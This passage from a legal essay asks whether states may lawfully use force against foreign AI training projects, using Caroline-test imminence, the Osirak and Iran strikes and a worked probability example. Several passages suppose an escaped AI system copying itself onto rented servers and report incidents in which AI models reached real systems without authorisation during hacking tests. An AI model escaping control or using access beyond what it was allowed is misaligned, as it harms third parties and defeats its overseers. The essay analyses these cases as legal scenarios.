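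Recent statements on cyber operations give Buchan firmer support. Australia and New Zealand both count the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of an operation, and he found no published government position that makes intent or negligence a condition. But "reasonably expected" also limits his view, because a state could still avoid responsibility for a result that no reasonable government would have foreseen. He treats foreseeability as part of causation, the link between the state's conduct and the damage, and not as a kind of fault. A government that tests a model's hacking skills after what happened at Hugging Face would find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

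Even if Buchan is right, a breach of Article 2(4) does not by itself entitle the victim to use force in self-defence, because Article 51 still requires an armed attack. Marques reads *Nicaragua* as making scale and effects decisive, whatever the state's intentions, but the judgment is less clear than that. The court said it was hard to decide whether some raids across Nicaragua's borders were armed attacks because it knew so little about their possible motivations. In *Oil Platforms* it noted that nobody had shown that the mine that struck one tanker was laid to harm that ship or other American vessels. Other lawyers maintain that the definition of an armed attack has no mental element, so an act can be an armed attack even if it results from a mistake by a person or a machine.

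A state that uses force in self-defence may be mistaken about the attack. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew took the plane for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that an honest mistake might not be unlawful, and several governments seemed to agree. Iran answered that even a genuine error would have been grossly negligent. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively proposed excusing honest and reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions, and he uses the *Caroline* formula to describe those situations. His proposal would not excuse a government that studied a foreign training run for four months and then bombed the wrong building, because it had plenty of time to deliberate.

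### Criminals misuse a released model

Most crime committed with AI will never be grave enough to count as an armed attack. In August, the Emirati newspaper The National (2026) published the strict view that only death, injury or substantial physical destruction can justify a military response. On this view, financial loss does not count, however large, and neither does breaking into critical systems without destroying anything. Some governments would set a lower threshold. Buchan records that Norway considers that ransomware against a country's banking system may be a use of force if it causes widespread economic damage.

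Harm to people is often indirect, which makes it hard to prove. In September 2020, ransomware closed the emergency department of the university hospital in Düsseldorf. An ambulance took a critically ill woman to another city instead, and she died. German prosecutors investigated a possible homicide but could not establish that the delay had killed her. If it is that hard to prove what caused one death when the victim and hospital are known, a government would need to explain its evidence very well before attributing hundreds of deaths to a criminal gang and the AI model the gang had used.

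The victim might want to act against the country where a company released the model instead of the criminals. *Nicaragua* is a serious obstacle to this. The court held that arming and training rebels can be a use of force, but that supplying them with weapons is not an armed attack. A government that merely allows a company to publish model weights for anyone to download has done less than that, because it has not chosen who receives them or what the recipients do with them. Bombing the company would also not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

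Some states want to add together a series of small attacks and treat them as a single armed attack. No court has endorsed this approach, but the International Court of Justice has not ruled it out. In *Nicaragua* it asked whether border raids amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, and in *Oil Platforms* it found the incidents too minor even when taken together. The approach counts only harm that has already occurred, so it might help a state that criminals had hacked repeatedly, but not one threatened by a neighbour's AI system that has grown more capable in training and has hurt nobody.

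### Hosts that are "unable or unwilling"

Some governments claim a right to use force against private groups on another state's territory without that state's consent. Under this "unable or unwilling" doctrine, the victim of an armed attack may act if the host state is unwilling or unable to deal with the group. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, follows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in tracing the doctrine to the law of neutrality, which allowed a country at war to act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral state did not stop them. She also treats the *Caroline* as an early example, because Ashburton had complained that an American militia regiment looked on while shots came from the American island itself.

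The United States relied on the doctrine in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. Terranova uses a count by Deeks and Elena Chachko that lists ten states as explicit supporters, including Britain, Germany, Turkey and Israel. Russia is on the list because it invoked similar reasoning about Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002, but by 2014 it insisted that force in Syria needed either the Syrian government's consent or a Security Council mandate. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba rejected the doctrine outright.

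Critics' main objection is that the victim state decides for itself whether the host state is able to act, with no outside check. Terranova adds that AI will make this worse because AI-enabled attacks are difficult to defend against, so more governments will count as unable, and the poorest will be the most exposed. She would drop the word "unable", so that states could use force only against hosts that could act but refuse.

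Even if the state hosting the training run has tried and failed to restrain the laboratory, the doctrine does not allow the neighbour to use force. It concerns where a state may respond to an armed attack and does not establish that there is one. Ashburton could cite cannon fire, but the neighbour can cite only the host's weak control over a company that has not yet hurt anyone. The host may still be failing in its own duty to prevent harm.

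If the laboratory's system has escaped and is killing people abroad, the host's ability to stop it does matter, but the usual tests of that ability suit the case badly. Irène Couzigou, whom Terranova cites, would ask whether there has been a pattern of attacks, and whether the host makes them a crime, investigates them and prosecutes those responsible. These are sensible questions about a government that shelters terrorists, but a host could do well on nearly all of them and still be unable to stop a system that acts within hours. California has sued OpenAI but has no statutory power to order a training run to stop, and a hostile government could cite whichever fact suited it. If "unable" means that the host cannot guarantee control, every country with a frontier laboratory may be unable, since the developers cannot guarantee it themselves.

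Those laboratories are mostly in the United States and China, which other countries will be reluctant to bomb under any legal theory. The doctrine is more likely to matter in a small country where an escaped system has copied itself onto rented servers that the government cannot find or does not know how to isolate. Disabling those servers would be much easier to defend than striking the laboratory that made the system. Deeks argues that the victim should normally ask the host to deal with the threat first and give it a reasonable time to respond. If the host let foreign engineers disconnect the servers, the case for force would disappear, and the host would be conceding far less than if it admitted foreign troops.

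## What "imminent" means, tested on strikes against nuclear programmes

Even if the neighbour can name the attack it fears and the state that would launch it, it must still show that the attack is imminent or has already begun. Lawyers disagree about what "imminent" requires, and they have argued about it mostly over nuclear programmes, which, like a training run, advance by steps that are not themselves attacks. A government builds a reactor or a hall of centrifuges, collects material for years and may or may not design a warhead. Other states have bombed such programmes several times since 1981, so there is a record of what they claimed and how the rest of the world responded.

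### What the requirement is for

The usual defence of a rule about timing is that closeness in time is evidence of other things, which matter more but are harder to check. Timing alone can look arbitrary, because a state that knew an attack would come next year would seem to have as good a reason to defend itself as a state that expected one tomorrow.

The most important question is whether the attack will come. Governments change their minds, and forecasts of their actions become less accurate further into the future. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) quotes the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, who argues that a state is less likely to make a mistake if it waits until a specific attack is about to happen, because its adversary is by then more likely to have shown its intentions. Waxman adds that waiting helps to ensure that the defender has tried everything short of force.

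The requirement also makes pretexts harder to invent. Almost any government can describe a rival as a future danger, and nobody can disprove a claim about events that have not happened. An invasion force on the border is much harder to fake. Deeks also notes that making early strikes lawful could lead to escalation, since each state might strike to prevent the other from striking first.

Self-defence requires prediction even after an attack, because the victim state may use force only if it expects the attacker to strike again. But that prediction concerns an enemy that has already shown it is willing to attack.

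Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), argued that Webster's formula was morally too strict, but that a general permission for preventive war was far too loose. He proposed that a state may strike first when its enemy clearly intends to injure it, has prepared actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel met this standard in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops near the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, although he doubted that Egypt meant to start the war. He did not think a rival's growing strength was enough to justify a strike, because states gain and lose power all the time, and fighting over each change would mean endless wars.

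In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban predicted that if every state followed a rule permitting preventive wars, there would be many more of them, because many pairs of rivals could invoke the rule against each other. But he made an exception for what he called rogue states, which have a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to do harm. An attack by such a state might be so probable that it no longer mattered how far off it was. This exception treats imminence as one kind of evidence that an attack is probable, which other evidence can replace. Its weakness is that the government deciding whether a rival is a rogue state is usually the one that wants to bomb it, so a test of character allows pretexts that a test of timing would rule out.

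### The narrower readings

Webster's formula does not contain the word "imminent", as O'Meara (2022) points out in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*. Webster called the necessity of self-defence "instant" and "overwhelming", and later lawyers applied the idea to the attack. Each reading of "imminent" is therefore an interpretation of custom that its supporters have to reconcile with Article 51.

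On the strictest reading, a state may not use force until an armed attack has begun. Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup defended this view, and Mary Ellen O'Connell, who allows no exception for imminent attacks, defends it now. They rely on the wording of Article 51 and want a clear line that leaves earlier dangers to the Security Council. Deeks considers this a minority view today, and even Brownlie conceded that a state might sometimes use force against an offensive operation that had not yet struck it. The International Court of Justice has twice declined to say whether states may use force against imminent attacks.

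Yoram Dinstein used the Japanese fleet bound for Pearl Harbor to argue that a state can act before the first blow lands and still comply with the text of Article 51. He called this interceptive self-defence. It requires only that the attacker be committed "in an ostensibly irrevocable way", even if the blow is still days off. The word "ostensibly" matters because the defender can judge only from outside. The Japanese fleet sailed with instructions to turn back if negotiations succeeded, but nobody watching it could have known that.

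A more common reading is that an attack is imminent when it is about to happen. In one of the few detailed studies of the term, the international lawyer Noam Lubell requires a specific and identifiable attack that is reasonably certain to occur in the foreseeable future. He treats necessity as a separate requirement, so force against an imminent attack could still be unlawful because a warning or a Security Council decision might prevent the attack. An awkward consequence of this reading is that if an attack were certain to come in two years, and a state could stop it only by acting today, the state would have to wait because the attack would not be imminent.

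### The wider readings

The political scientist Michael Doyle has observed that almost no use of force in history satisfies Webster's words. Many who share his doubts ask instead when the defender will lose its chance to act. The test in the first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) is whether waiting would reasonably be expected to leave the state unable to defend itself effectively when the attack starts. On this "last window of opportunity" reading, the attack may be a long way off.

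Its supporters usually add that the opponent must have the intent and the capacity to attack. Deeks gives the example of a state that stores weapons of mass destruction. Another state might lawfully attack the store if it had concrete intelligence that the owner was about to give nuclear weapons to terrorists, but a general worry that this could happen one day would not be enough.

The condition about intent matters most, because the defender's window for a strike can be closing even when an attack by the rival is no more likely. The rival may, for example, be digging a tunnel too deep for the defender's bombs or buying better air defences.

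Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the chief legal adviser of the British Foreign Office, published a list of factors in 2012 that includes the closing window among other things. A state should consider:

- how serious and how immediate the threat is;
- how probable an attack is;
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- how much harm it would probably do if nobody prevented it;
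- whether there will be later chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

The United States adopted this list in 2016, and Britain and Australia adopted it in 2017. Bethlehem wrote it for attacks by terrorist groups, and O'Meara finds it unclear whether the three governments would apply it to other states. The list also gives no weights to its factors. A government could therefore argue that an attack was imminent because it would be catastrophic, even if it was not very likely, and nothing in the list would rule out that argument.

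O'Meara concludes that imminence, once it depends on all the circumstances, is just another name for necessity. The test is then whether force is, at that moment, the only reasonable way to stop an attack that the state has positively identified. He thinks this is stricter than it sounds, because the further off an attack is, the harder it is to prove and the more time there is for the attacker to change course or for diplomacy to work. Timing therefore still matters as evidence, though it is no longer a separate condition. On his account, a merely latent danger never justifies force, however grave it is.

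Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer at West Point, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He argues that necessity was always the real *Caroline* test, and that lawyers misread Webster when they turned imminence into a precondition. His version has three conditions:

- a state or other actor must threaten or commit an armed attack, or "measures tantamount to one";
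- alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable;
- competent intelligence must show that the state needs to use force now to protect its "national security interests".

Oakley argues that the imminence test covers some threats too minor to justify force and excludes some that do justify it. A border skirmish may be imminent without threatening anyone's security. A state may also be approaching what he calls strategic immunity, the point at which attacking it would do the attacker unacceptable harm, while any attack by it is still years away. He thinks force can become the last resort well before any such attack, and he openly calls its use then preventive self-defence. But he thinks a government that strikes on this basis must publicly explain its evidence on all three conditions.

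Oakley is right that Webster was describing a necessity, and O'Meara reads the sentence the same way. But Webster also required that there be "no moment for deliberation", and Oakley's conditions include no equivalent. The phrase "national security interests" is a bigger problem. The International Court of Justice held in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect perceived security interests beyond the article's strict limits.

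Oakley also stretches Dinstein's idea of commitment. He suggests that a state has in effect committed itself to a course of action if it is building weapons able to destroy another state and has the intent and ability to use them. But a weapons programme, unlike a missile launch, can be reversed. South Africa built nuclear bombs and dismantled them, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003.

### Osirak, 1981

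On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, usually called Osirak, that Iraq was about to start up. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence against a threat of "nuclear obliteration", because Iraq meant to make bombs there and use them on Israel. It also said it had to strike before the reactor went "hot", because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over a populated area. This was a last window argument, made decades before the phrase became common in legal writing, and it closely resembles the final item on Bethlehem's list.

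The evidence of capability was mixed. The reactor could have served peaceful purposes, and Iraq was building it openly and allowed inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to visit. Iraq was plainly hostile to Israel, but it was some years from having a nuclear weapon, and Israel did not point to a planned nuclear attack.

Every state that took part in the Security Council debates denounced the raid. Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on 19 June, condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter. Governments gave different reasons. Some took the strictest reading and said there had been no armed attack. Many rejected the use of force against a danger that was not imminent. Britain said there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity.

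There are two versions of the American position. O'Meara records that the United States based its view solely on the conviction that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes a broader American view: no evidence showed that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and the capacity to injure or even destroy another state is not by itself a sufficient basis for force. Failed talks might have made Israel's strike lawful under the first version, but would have made no difference under the second.

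Walzer later suggested that the raid might have been justified because, although the Iraqi threat was not imminent, an immediate attack was the only reasonable response to it. Later events make that harder to accept. Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret, and inspectors discovered the scale of the effort only after the Gulf War of 1991. Even if the raid was the last chance to destroy that reactor, there were later chances to stop Iraq from getting a bomb, and the raid may have encouraged Iraq to try harder.

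Israel bombed another reactor in September 2007, this time in Syria, and other governments said almost nothing. Deeks considers whether fear of unpredictable states having nuclear weapons had changed those governments' view of the law, but she notes that the facts were also different. Syria had built the reactor secretly, probably with North Korean help, and the CIA soon published a video arguing that its purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. Deeks says that one muted reaction cannot establish a new rule. Another reason for caution is that Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018, and in 2007 it offered no legal claim for other governments to accept or reject.

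### The 2002 doctrine and the invasion of Iraq

In September 2002 the George W. Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that reserved the right to act first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an enemy's attack. The administration argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction could strike with little warning, and that a country would have few ways to protect its people once they did. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood made a more limited argument, that a state could reasonably treat an attack with such weapons as imminent in circumstances where a conventional attack would not qualify.

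The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the obvious test of the doctrine, but the United States gave a different legal justification. It argued that Iraq had materially breached the ceasefire terms the Security Council set after the Gulf War, and that this breach gave the United States authority to use force. Finucane stresses that this was a claim about the Council's powers and did not rely on preventive self-defence. Many governments and lawyers rejected this argument too, but their objections to it were not a rejection of the doctrine.

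The invasion still shows how a forecast can go wrong. American and British officials had said that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles, and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The officials had large intelligence services and months to check, and they believed, or at least said, that they had met Oakley's requirement of competent intelligence, so it is hard to see what that requirement would have added before the war.

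In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General replied to the doctrine. It accepted a right to act against an imminent attack, but said that states with good arguments for preventive force should put them to the Security Council. If the Council refused, the panel said, there would by definition be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. This assumes that options remain open while a state waits, which supporters of the last window reading deny. Their objection has some force against the claim that there would by definition be time, but less against the conclusion that states should go to the Council, since a state that believes its window is closing can make that argument there too.

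Few governments backed the doctrine. Britain rejected it in 2004, and so has the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half of the world's states. O'Meara finds almost no support for it in practice outside the United States and Israel. By 2016 the American government again required that an attack be imminent before it would use force in self-defence, though its legal adviser said an attack could be imminent even if nobody knew where it would happen or exactly what form it would take. In 2017 the British Attorney General said the timing could be unknown too.

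### Iran, June 2025

On 13 June 2025, while American and Iranian negotiators were in the middle of talks, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, military bases and senior officials. The Israeli army called the operation pre-emptive, but the Israel Democracy Institute noted that Israel at first gave no clear legal argument and did not notify the Security Council under Article 51. Israel sent the Council a letter on 17 June. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, claiming to act in collective self-defence of Israel. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, reads both governments as arguing that this was the last window of opportunity.

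Iran's capability was much more advanced than Iraq's. It held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is technically a short step from weapons grade, and the IAEA's governing board had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the attack. Iran's intentions were harder to establish. Its leaders had called for the end of Israel for decades, and it supplied weapons to groups that fought Israel. But Tulsi Gabbard, the American Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel could show that Iran was able to make a bomb soon and wanted Israel gone, but not that Iran had decided to make a bomb, let alone use it.

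Marko Milanovic argued within hours that Israel's operation against Iran was almost certainly illegal. He set out three positions, summarised by Middle East Eye. The first allows force to prevent future threats, especially existential ones, and most international lawyers consider it untenable. The second allows force against imminent attacks, and the third only once an attack has occurred. He accepts that imminence can have a causal sense, in which the attacker intends and is able to attack and this is the last opportunity to prevent it. Even then, Israel's difficulty was proving intent. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque, who found no Iranian attack under way or about to occur. Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) also rejects self-defence as a basis for bombing the nuclear sites.

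Some serious lawyers disagreed. Michael Schmitt, who directed the *Tallinn Manual* project and was writing about the last window as early as 1992, was open to treating the June operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen did not think the attack Israel feared was imminent. They argued instead that Israel was responding to an ongoing armed attack, because Hamas, Hezbollah and other armed groups had been attacking it since 7 October 2023 with Iran's substantial involvement. They restate this argument in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026).

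If that is correct, Israel did not need to show imminence. Under the *Nicaragua* rule, supplying weapons to an armed group is not an armed attack, so the argument depends on proof that Iran did much more than supply them. Iran had also fired missiles and drones at Israel directly in April and October 2024. In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), Finucane replies that both barrages came after Israeli attacks, the first on Iranian officials in Damascus.

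The United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, according to Just Security, while several members of the Security Council called the operation illegal. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, condemned it as a gross violation of the Charter. Saying that Israel has a right of self-defence does not quite mean that it was exercising that right on 13 June, so governments could use such statements to support Israel without taking a legal position.

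### Iran, from 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The case for imminence was weaker than in June, largely because the June strikes had by all accounts set back the nuclear programme, as Shany and Cohen observe. Shortly before the war the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that Iran was "not enriching right now", though it was trying to reach the point where it could. Gabbard testified in March that Iran could begin to develop an intercontinental missile before 2035 if it chose to. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the week after the attack.

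American officials changed their explanation several times. President Donald Trump said that the Iranians "were going to attack first". His ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a continuing series of attacks. The White House letter to Congress of 2 March did not mention an imminent attack. The United States called the threat imminent in its letter to the Security Council on 10 March, but argued that imminence must take account of Iran's conduct over decades. In a longer statement on 21 April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, described the operation as the latest round of an armed conflict already under way. Finucane notes that by then the claim of an imminent attack had disappeared.

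Rubio gave another explanation on 2 March, which he later withdrew. He said Israel was going to attack Iran anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces, so the United States had struck first to protect them. Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli international lawyer quoted by D'Alessandra, answers that a state cannot claim to be preventing retaliation for an attack in which it is taking part, because it could avert the retaliation by withdrawing. He says a state that merely has influence must first use it to dissuade the attacker. The United States had supplied intelligence for the strike that killed Khamenei. Without Lieblich's rule, two allies could always make an attack lawful for one of them by arranging for the other to go first.

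Supporters of the war mostly relied on arguments other than imminence. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general who teaches law at Duke University, defended the operations in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). He set aside the many political reasons that commentators had counted and focused on what the White House had formally told Congress. JINSA, an American think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, conceded that the government might struggle to answer criticism about imminence without releasing secret information, and found the idea of a continuing armed conflict more compelling.

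Finucane objects that this confuses the law on how states must fight with the law on when they may go to war. Capturing a single soldier can be enough to create an armed conflict, and that cannot give either side a right to launch a war years later. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. Trump had also announced an official end to the fighting in June 2025.

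Shany and Cohen set out what they regard as the best available legal case for Israel. On this argument, the Iranian attack that Israel had faced in June was not over, because Iran had shown that it meant to resume fighting and had kept supporting its allies. Iran was also rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes at new sites that Israel would not be able to hit, which made this the last window of opportunity. Shany and Cohen still doubt that the case succeeds, because several ceasefires had stopped or sharply reduced the fighting and the nuclear danger was further away than it had been in June. Schmitt and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion before the attack, writing that the justification he had considered possible in 2025 no longer existed.

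Oakley's conditions do not justify the operation either, although he wrote his article five weeks into the war and alluded to a recent campaign against a state nearing strategic immunity. He would accept the repeated breakdown of talks with Iran as evidence that diplomacy was impracticable, and he does not think it matters how recently the two sides had met. But he also requires competent intelligence and a full public explanation. The American government's own counterterrorism chief had disputed the threat, and the government kept changing its public account. The claim that the window for a strike was closing might have been more convincing if Israel or the United States had published evidence about the new sites.

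### What other governments accepted

States reacted more mildly in 2026 than in 1981. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand declined to judge its legality. Spain and Italy called it unlawful, and France criticised its legality while blaming Iran for the wider escalation. China and Russia condemned the operation. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response, which had hit countries that were not taking part. More than a hundred international lawyers based in the United States signed a letter calling the attack a clear violation of the Charter (Dannenbaum, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026, *Over 100 international law experts warn*).

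A mild reaction could be the beginning of a new rule, because customary law changes when states act in a new way and others accept the practice as law. The shift from unanimous condemnation in 1981 to near silence in 2007 and open sympathy in 2026 could be read as acceptance. The Security Council's silence after 2025 proves little, since the United States can veto any resolution, and the statements of individual governments are better evidence.

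Hardly any sympathetic governments defended the legal argument. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said classifying the events under international law would have little effect, and that this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said international law was not the only framework one could apply. His Belgian counterpart, Maxime Prévot, said the operation did not comply with the norms but was justified for global security. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, later called the strikes inconsistent with international law, even though his government had supported them. Britain at first refused to let American forces attack from Diego Garcia, a base the two countries operate jointly.

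A government that excuses a breach still treats it as a breach. Shany and Cohen compare this attitude to many states' view that NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia over Kosovo was illegal but legitimate. They also see traces of the right of self-preservation that nineteenth-century states claimed when their survival was in danger, and they fear that other governments would abuse it. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to their article, rejects the suggestion that the law should change to accommodate such attacks.

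The narrower right to act against an imminent armed attack has more support. Japan, India, Estonia, the Netherlands and Turkey are among the states that have recently asserted or recognised it. Iran did so in 2019, when it condemned an Israeli strike in Syria and claimed a right to defend itself against any imminent attack by Israel. O'Meara still thinks state practice is too divided to settle the matter, because many other states reject any use of force before an attack. Few of the governments that recognise the right have explained what they mean by "imminent". Only the United States, Britain and Australia have done so in any detail, and all three were writing mainly about terrorists.

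States that bomb weapons programmes have also been reluctant to rely on the widest readings of "imminent". The United States relied on Security Council resolutions in 2003 and eventually on a continuing conflict in 2026. Israel kept quiet about its 2007 strike. Israel made the clearest claims that time to act was running out, in 1981 and June 2025. The whole Security Council rejected the 1981 claim. In 2025, even friendly governments mostly spoke of a general right of self-defence and said little about whether an Iranian attack was imminent.

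## Where gradual growth in AI capability breaks the test

When Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, it could at least point to a deadline, because it said it had to strike before the reactor went "hot". An AI project seldom has such a deadline. Other states see, at best, test scores that rise from month to month, which causes four problems for the Caroline test. First, no single step in the project makes the danger immediate. Second, a danger that takes months to develop leaves time to try something other than force. Third, convincing evidence may arrive only after force would no longer work. Fourth, whether anyone gets hurt depends on decisions that people have not yet made.

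### A project with invented numbers

Suppose the company trains a series of models over more than a year, each better than the last at breaking into the computers that run power grids. Suppose also that the neighbour can estimate two probabilities in any month *t*. The chance that the project will end in catastrophe if nobody interferes is 0.05 + 0.04*t*. The chance that a strike would stop the project is 0.9 − 0.07*t*, which falls over time because the company copies its model weights to more places, rents more data centres and hires more people who could start again. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be much vaguer.

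| Month | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that a strike works | Chance that a strike prevents a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 17% | 69% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 25% | 55% | 13.8% |
| 6 | 29% | 48% | 13.9% |
| 8 | 37% | 34% | 12.6% |
| 12 | 53% | 6% | 3.2% |

In no month is catastrophe more likely than not while a strike still works at least half the time. Catastrophe doesn't become more likely than not until month 12, when a strike works 6 percent of the time. To have at least an even chance of success, the neighbour has to strike by month 5, when three targets in four would have been harmless. The last column multiplies the two probabilities and peaks at about 14 percent in month 6, so even then about six strikes in seven would either hit a harmless project or fail to stop a dangerous one.

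The estimate reaches 53 percent next year only for projects that keep growing. A government that knew a project would reach that figure should raise its estimate today, but it doesn't know which projects will keep growing. For example, five of 100 projects might be heading for catastrophe in month 0. By month 5, the owners of most of the others have dropped them or made them safe, and the five are a quarter of the 20 that remain. By month 12, they are about half of the nine or so that remain. Waiting therefore lets harmless projects drop off the list without anyone bombing them.

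But waiting also means stopping fewer dangerous projects. If the neighbour strikes all 20 projects in month 5, it hits 15 harmless ones and stops, on average, 2.75 of the five dangerous ones. If it strikes in month 12, it hits four or five harmless ones but stops, on average, only 0.3 of the dangerous ones.

### No month is the moment of danger

On the common reading, an attack is imminent when it is about to happen, so there must be some time at which it becomes imminent. If it was not imminent in month 5, it does not seem to become so in month 6, when the chance of catastrophe is only four percentage points higher. The same is true of every other pair of neighbouring months, so there seems to be no month in which the attack becomes imminent.

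This argument proves too much, since it would also imply that no child ever becomes an adult, because nobody does so overnight. A boundary can be vague and still separate clear cases, and a training project is clearly more dangerous in month 12 than in month 1. The law uses a fixed birthday to mark the start of adulthood, and it could use a test score as the threshold for a training project.

The reply works only if somebody chooses the score beforehand. A legislature sets the age of adulthood for everyone before any particular child's case reaches a court. The Caroline test has no legislature, so a state that wanted to strike would choose the score itself, after looking at the project it wanted to stop.

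### Steps that happen on a particular day

Even if AI capability grows gradually, AI projects include events that happen on a particular date, such as starting a training run, connecting a model to the internet, publishing its weights or handing research over to AI systems. A threat could count as imminent when one of these events happens. This would work only if other governments could notice the event, harm was likely soon afterwards, and force would still be useful.

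The start of a training run can be dated, but companies start runs all the time and hardly any of them hurt anyone. In the example, treating the start as the moment of imminence means striking in month 0, when 95 of 100 targets would have been harmless. The start date can also be unclear, because developers pause, resume and extend training, as OpenAI did several times in 2026.

Internet access seems more promising, because a model without it can do little outside the laboratory, but a model can be connected without anyone deciding to connect it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking hacking tests whose instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

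Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online. That search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering material for outside evaluators. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If the developer needed seven months to learn that its model had been online, a foreign government could hardly have treated the connection as a warning. Even a government that noticed it would have learned little, since ordinary commercial models use the internet every day.

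Publishing model weights is the clearest event of all. It is public, happens at a definite time, and cannot be reversed once people have downloaded the file. It fits Dinstein's idea of an attacker that has committed itself, except that the company has not committed itself to attacking anyone. A strike after publication would be useless, so the neighbour would have to act between the announcement and the release. In those days or weeks, the host government could still order the company to wait, or the neighbour could ask the company directly. A strike would also be a poor way to prevent the release, because the company probably has copies of the weights elsewhere.

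Recent experience suggests that the handover of AI research to AI systems happens gradually rather than all at once. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company added that it might plausibly have passed that factor. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

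Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from its findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

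People with access to a company's private data were still arguing in November about whether the company had crossed a line in July. Nobody would dispute that a line had been crossed if AI were speeding up research tenfold, but a state that waits for a case that clear has probably given up the advantage of treating an early event as the point when the threat becomes imminent.

### Time to try something else

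Webster required that there be no choice of means and no moment for deliberation. A state that has watched a project for four months has had both. It could have asked the host state to step in, offered to pay for safeguards, demanded an inspection or gone to the Security Council. On this argument, a danger that builds slowly fails the necessity requirement because the state has time to try other measures.

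The best reply is that necessity depends on which options are left, and time alone does not make alternatives work. If the host has refused every request, the neighbour may have as few options in month 5 as a country facing an incoming missile.

To test this reply on the example, suppose an inspection takes two months and the neighbour wants at least an even chance that a strike would work. Month 5 is the last month with such a chance, so the neighbour can ask for an inspection as late as month 3 and still act on the result. Force is therefore not a last resort before month 4. From month 4, an inspection would end in month 6 or later, when a strike works less than half the time. Months 4 and 5 are the only months when it is too late to inspect but a strike is still likely enough to work, and in those months at least 75 percent of targets would be harmless.

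Suppose also that the inspection could tell dangerous projects from harmless ones without error. Of the 100 projects, 29 are still growing in month 3. Striking all of them at once would hit 24 harmless projects and stop about 3.5 of the five dangerous ones. Inspecting first and striking only the dangerous ones in month 5 would hit no harmless projects and stop 2.75 dangerous ones, so waiting would allow about 0.7 more catastrophes. Someone who expected each catastrophe to kill millions of people might object to waiting, but the law on necessity requires it, because a state may not attack 24 innocent projects to improve its chances of stopping five others.

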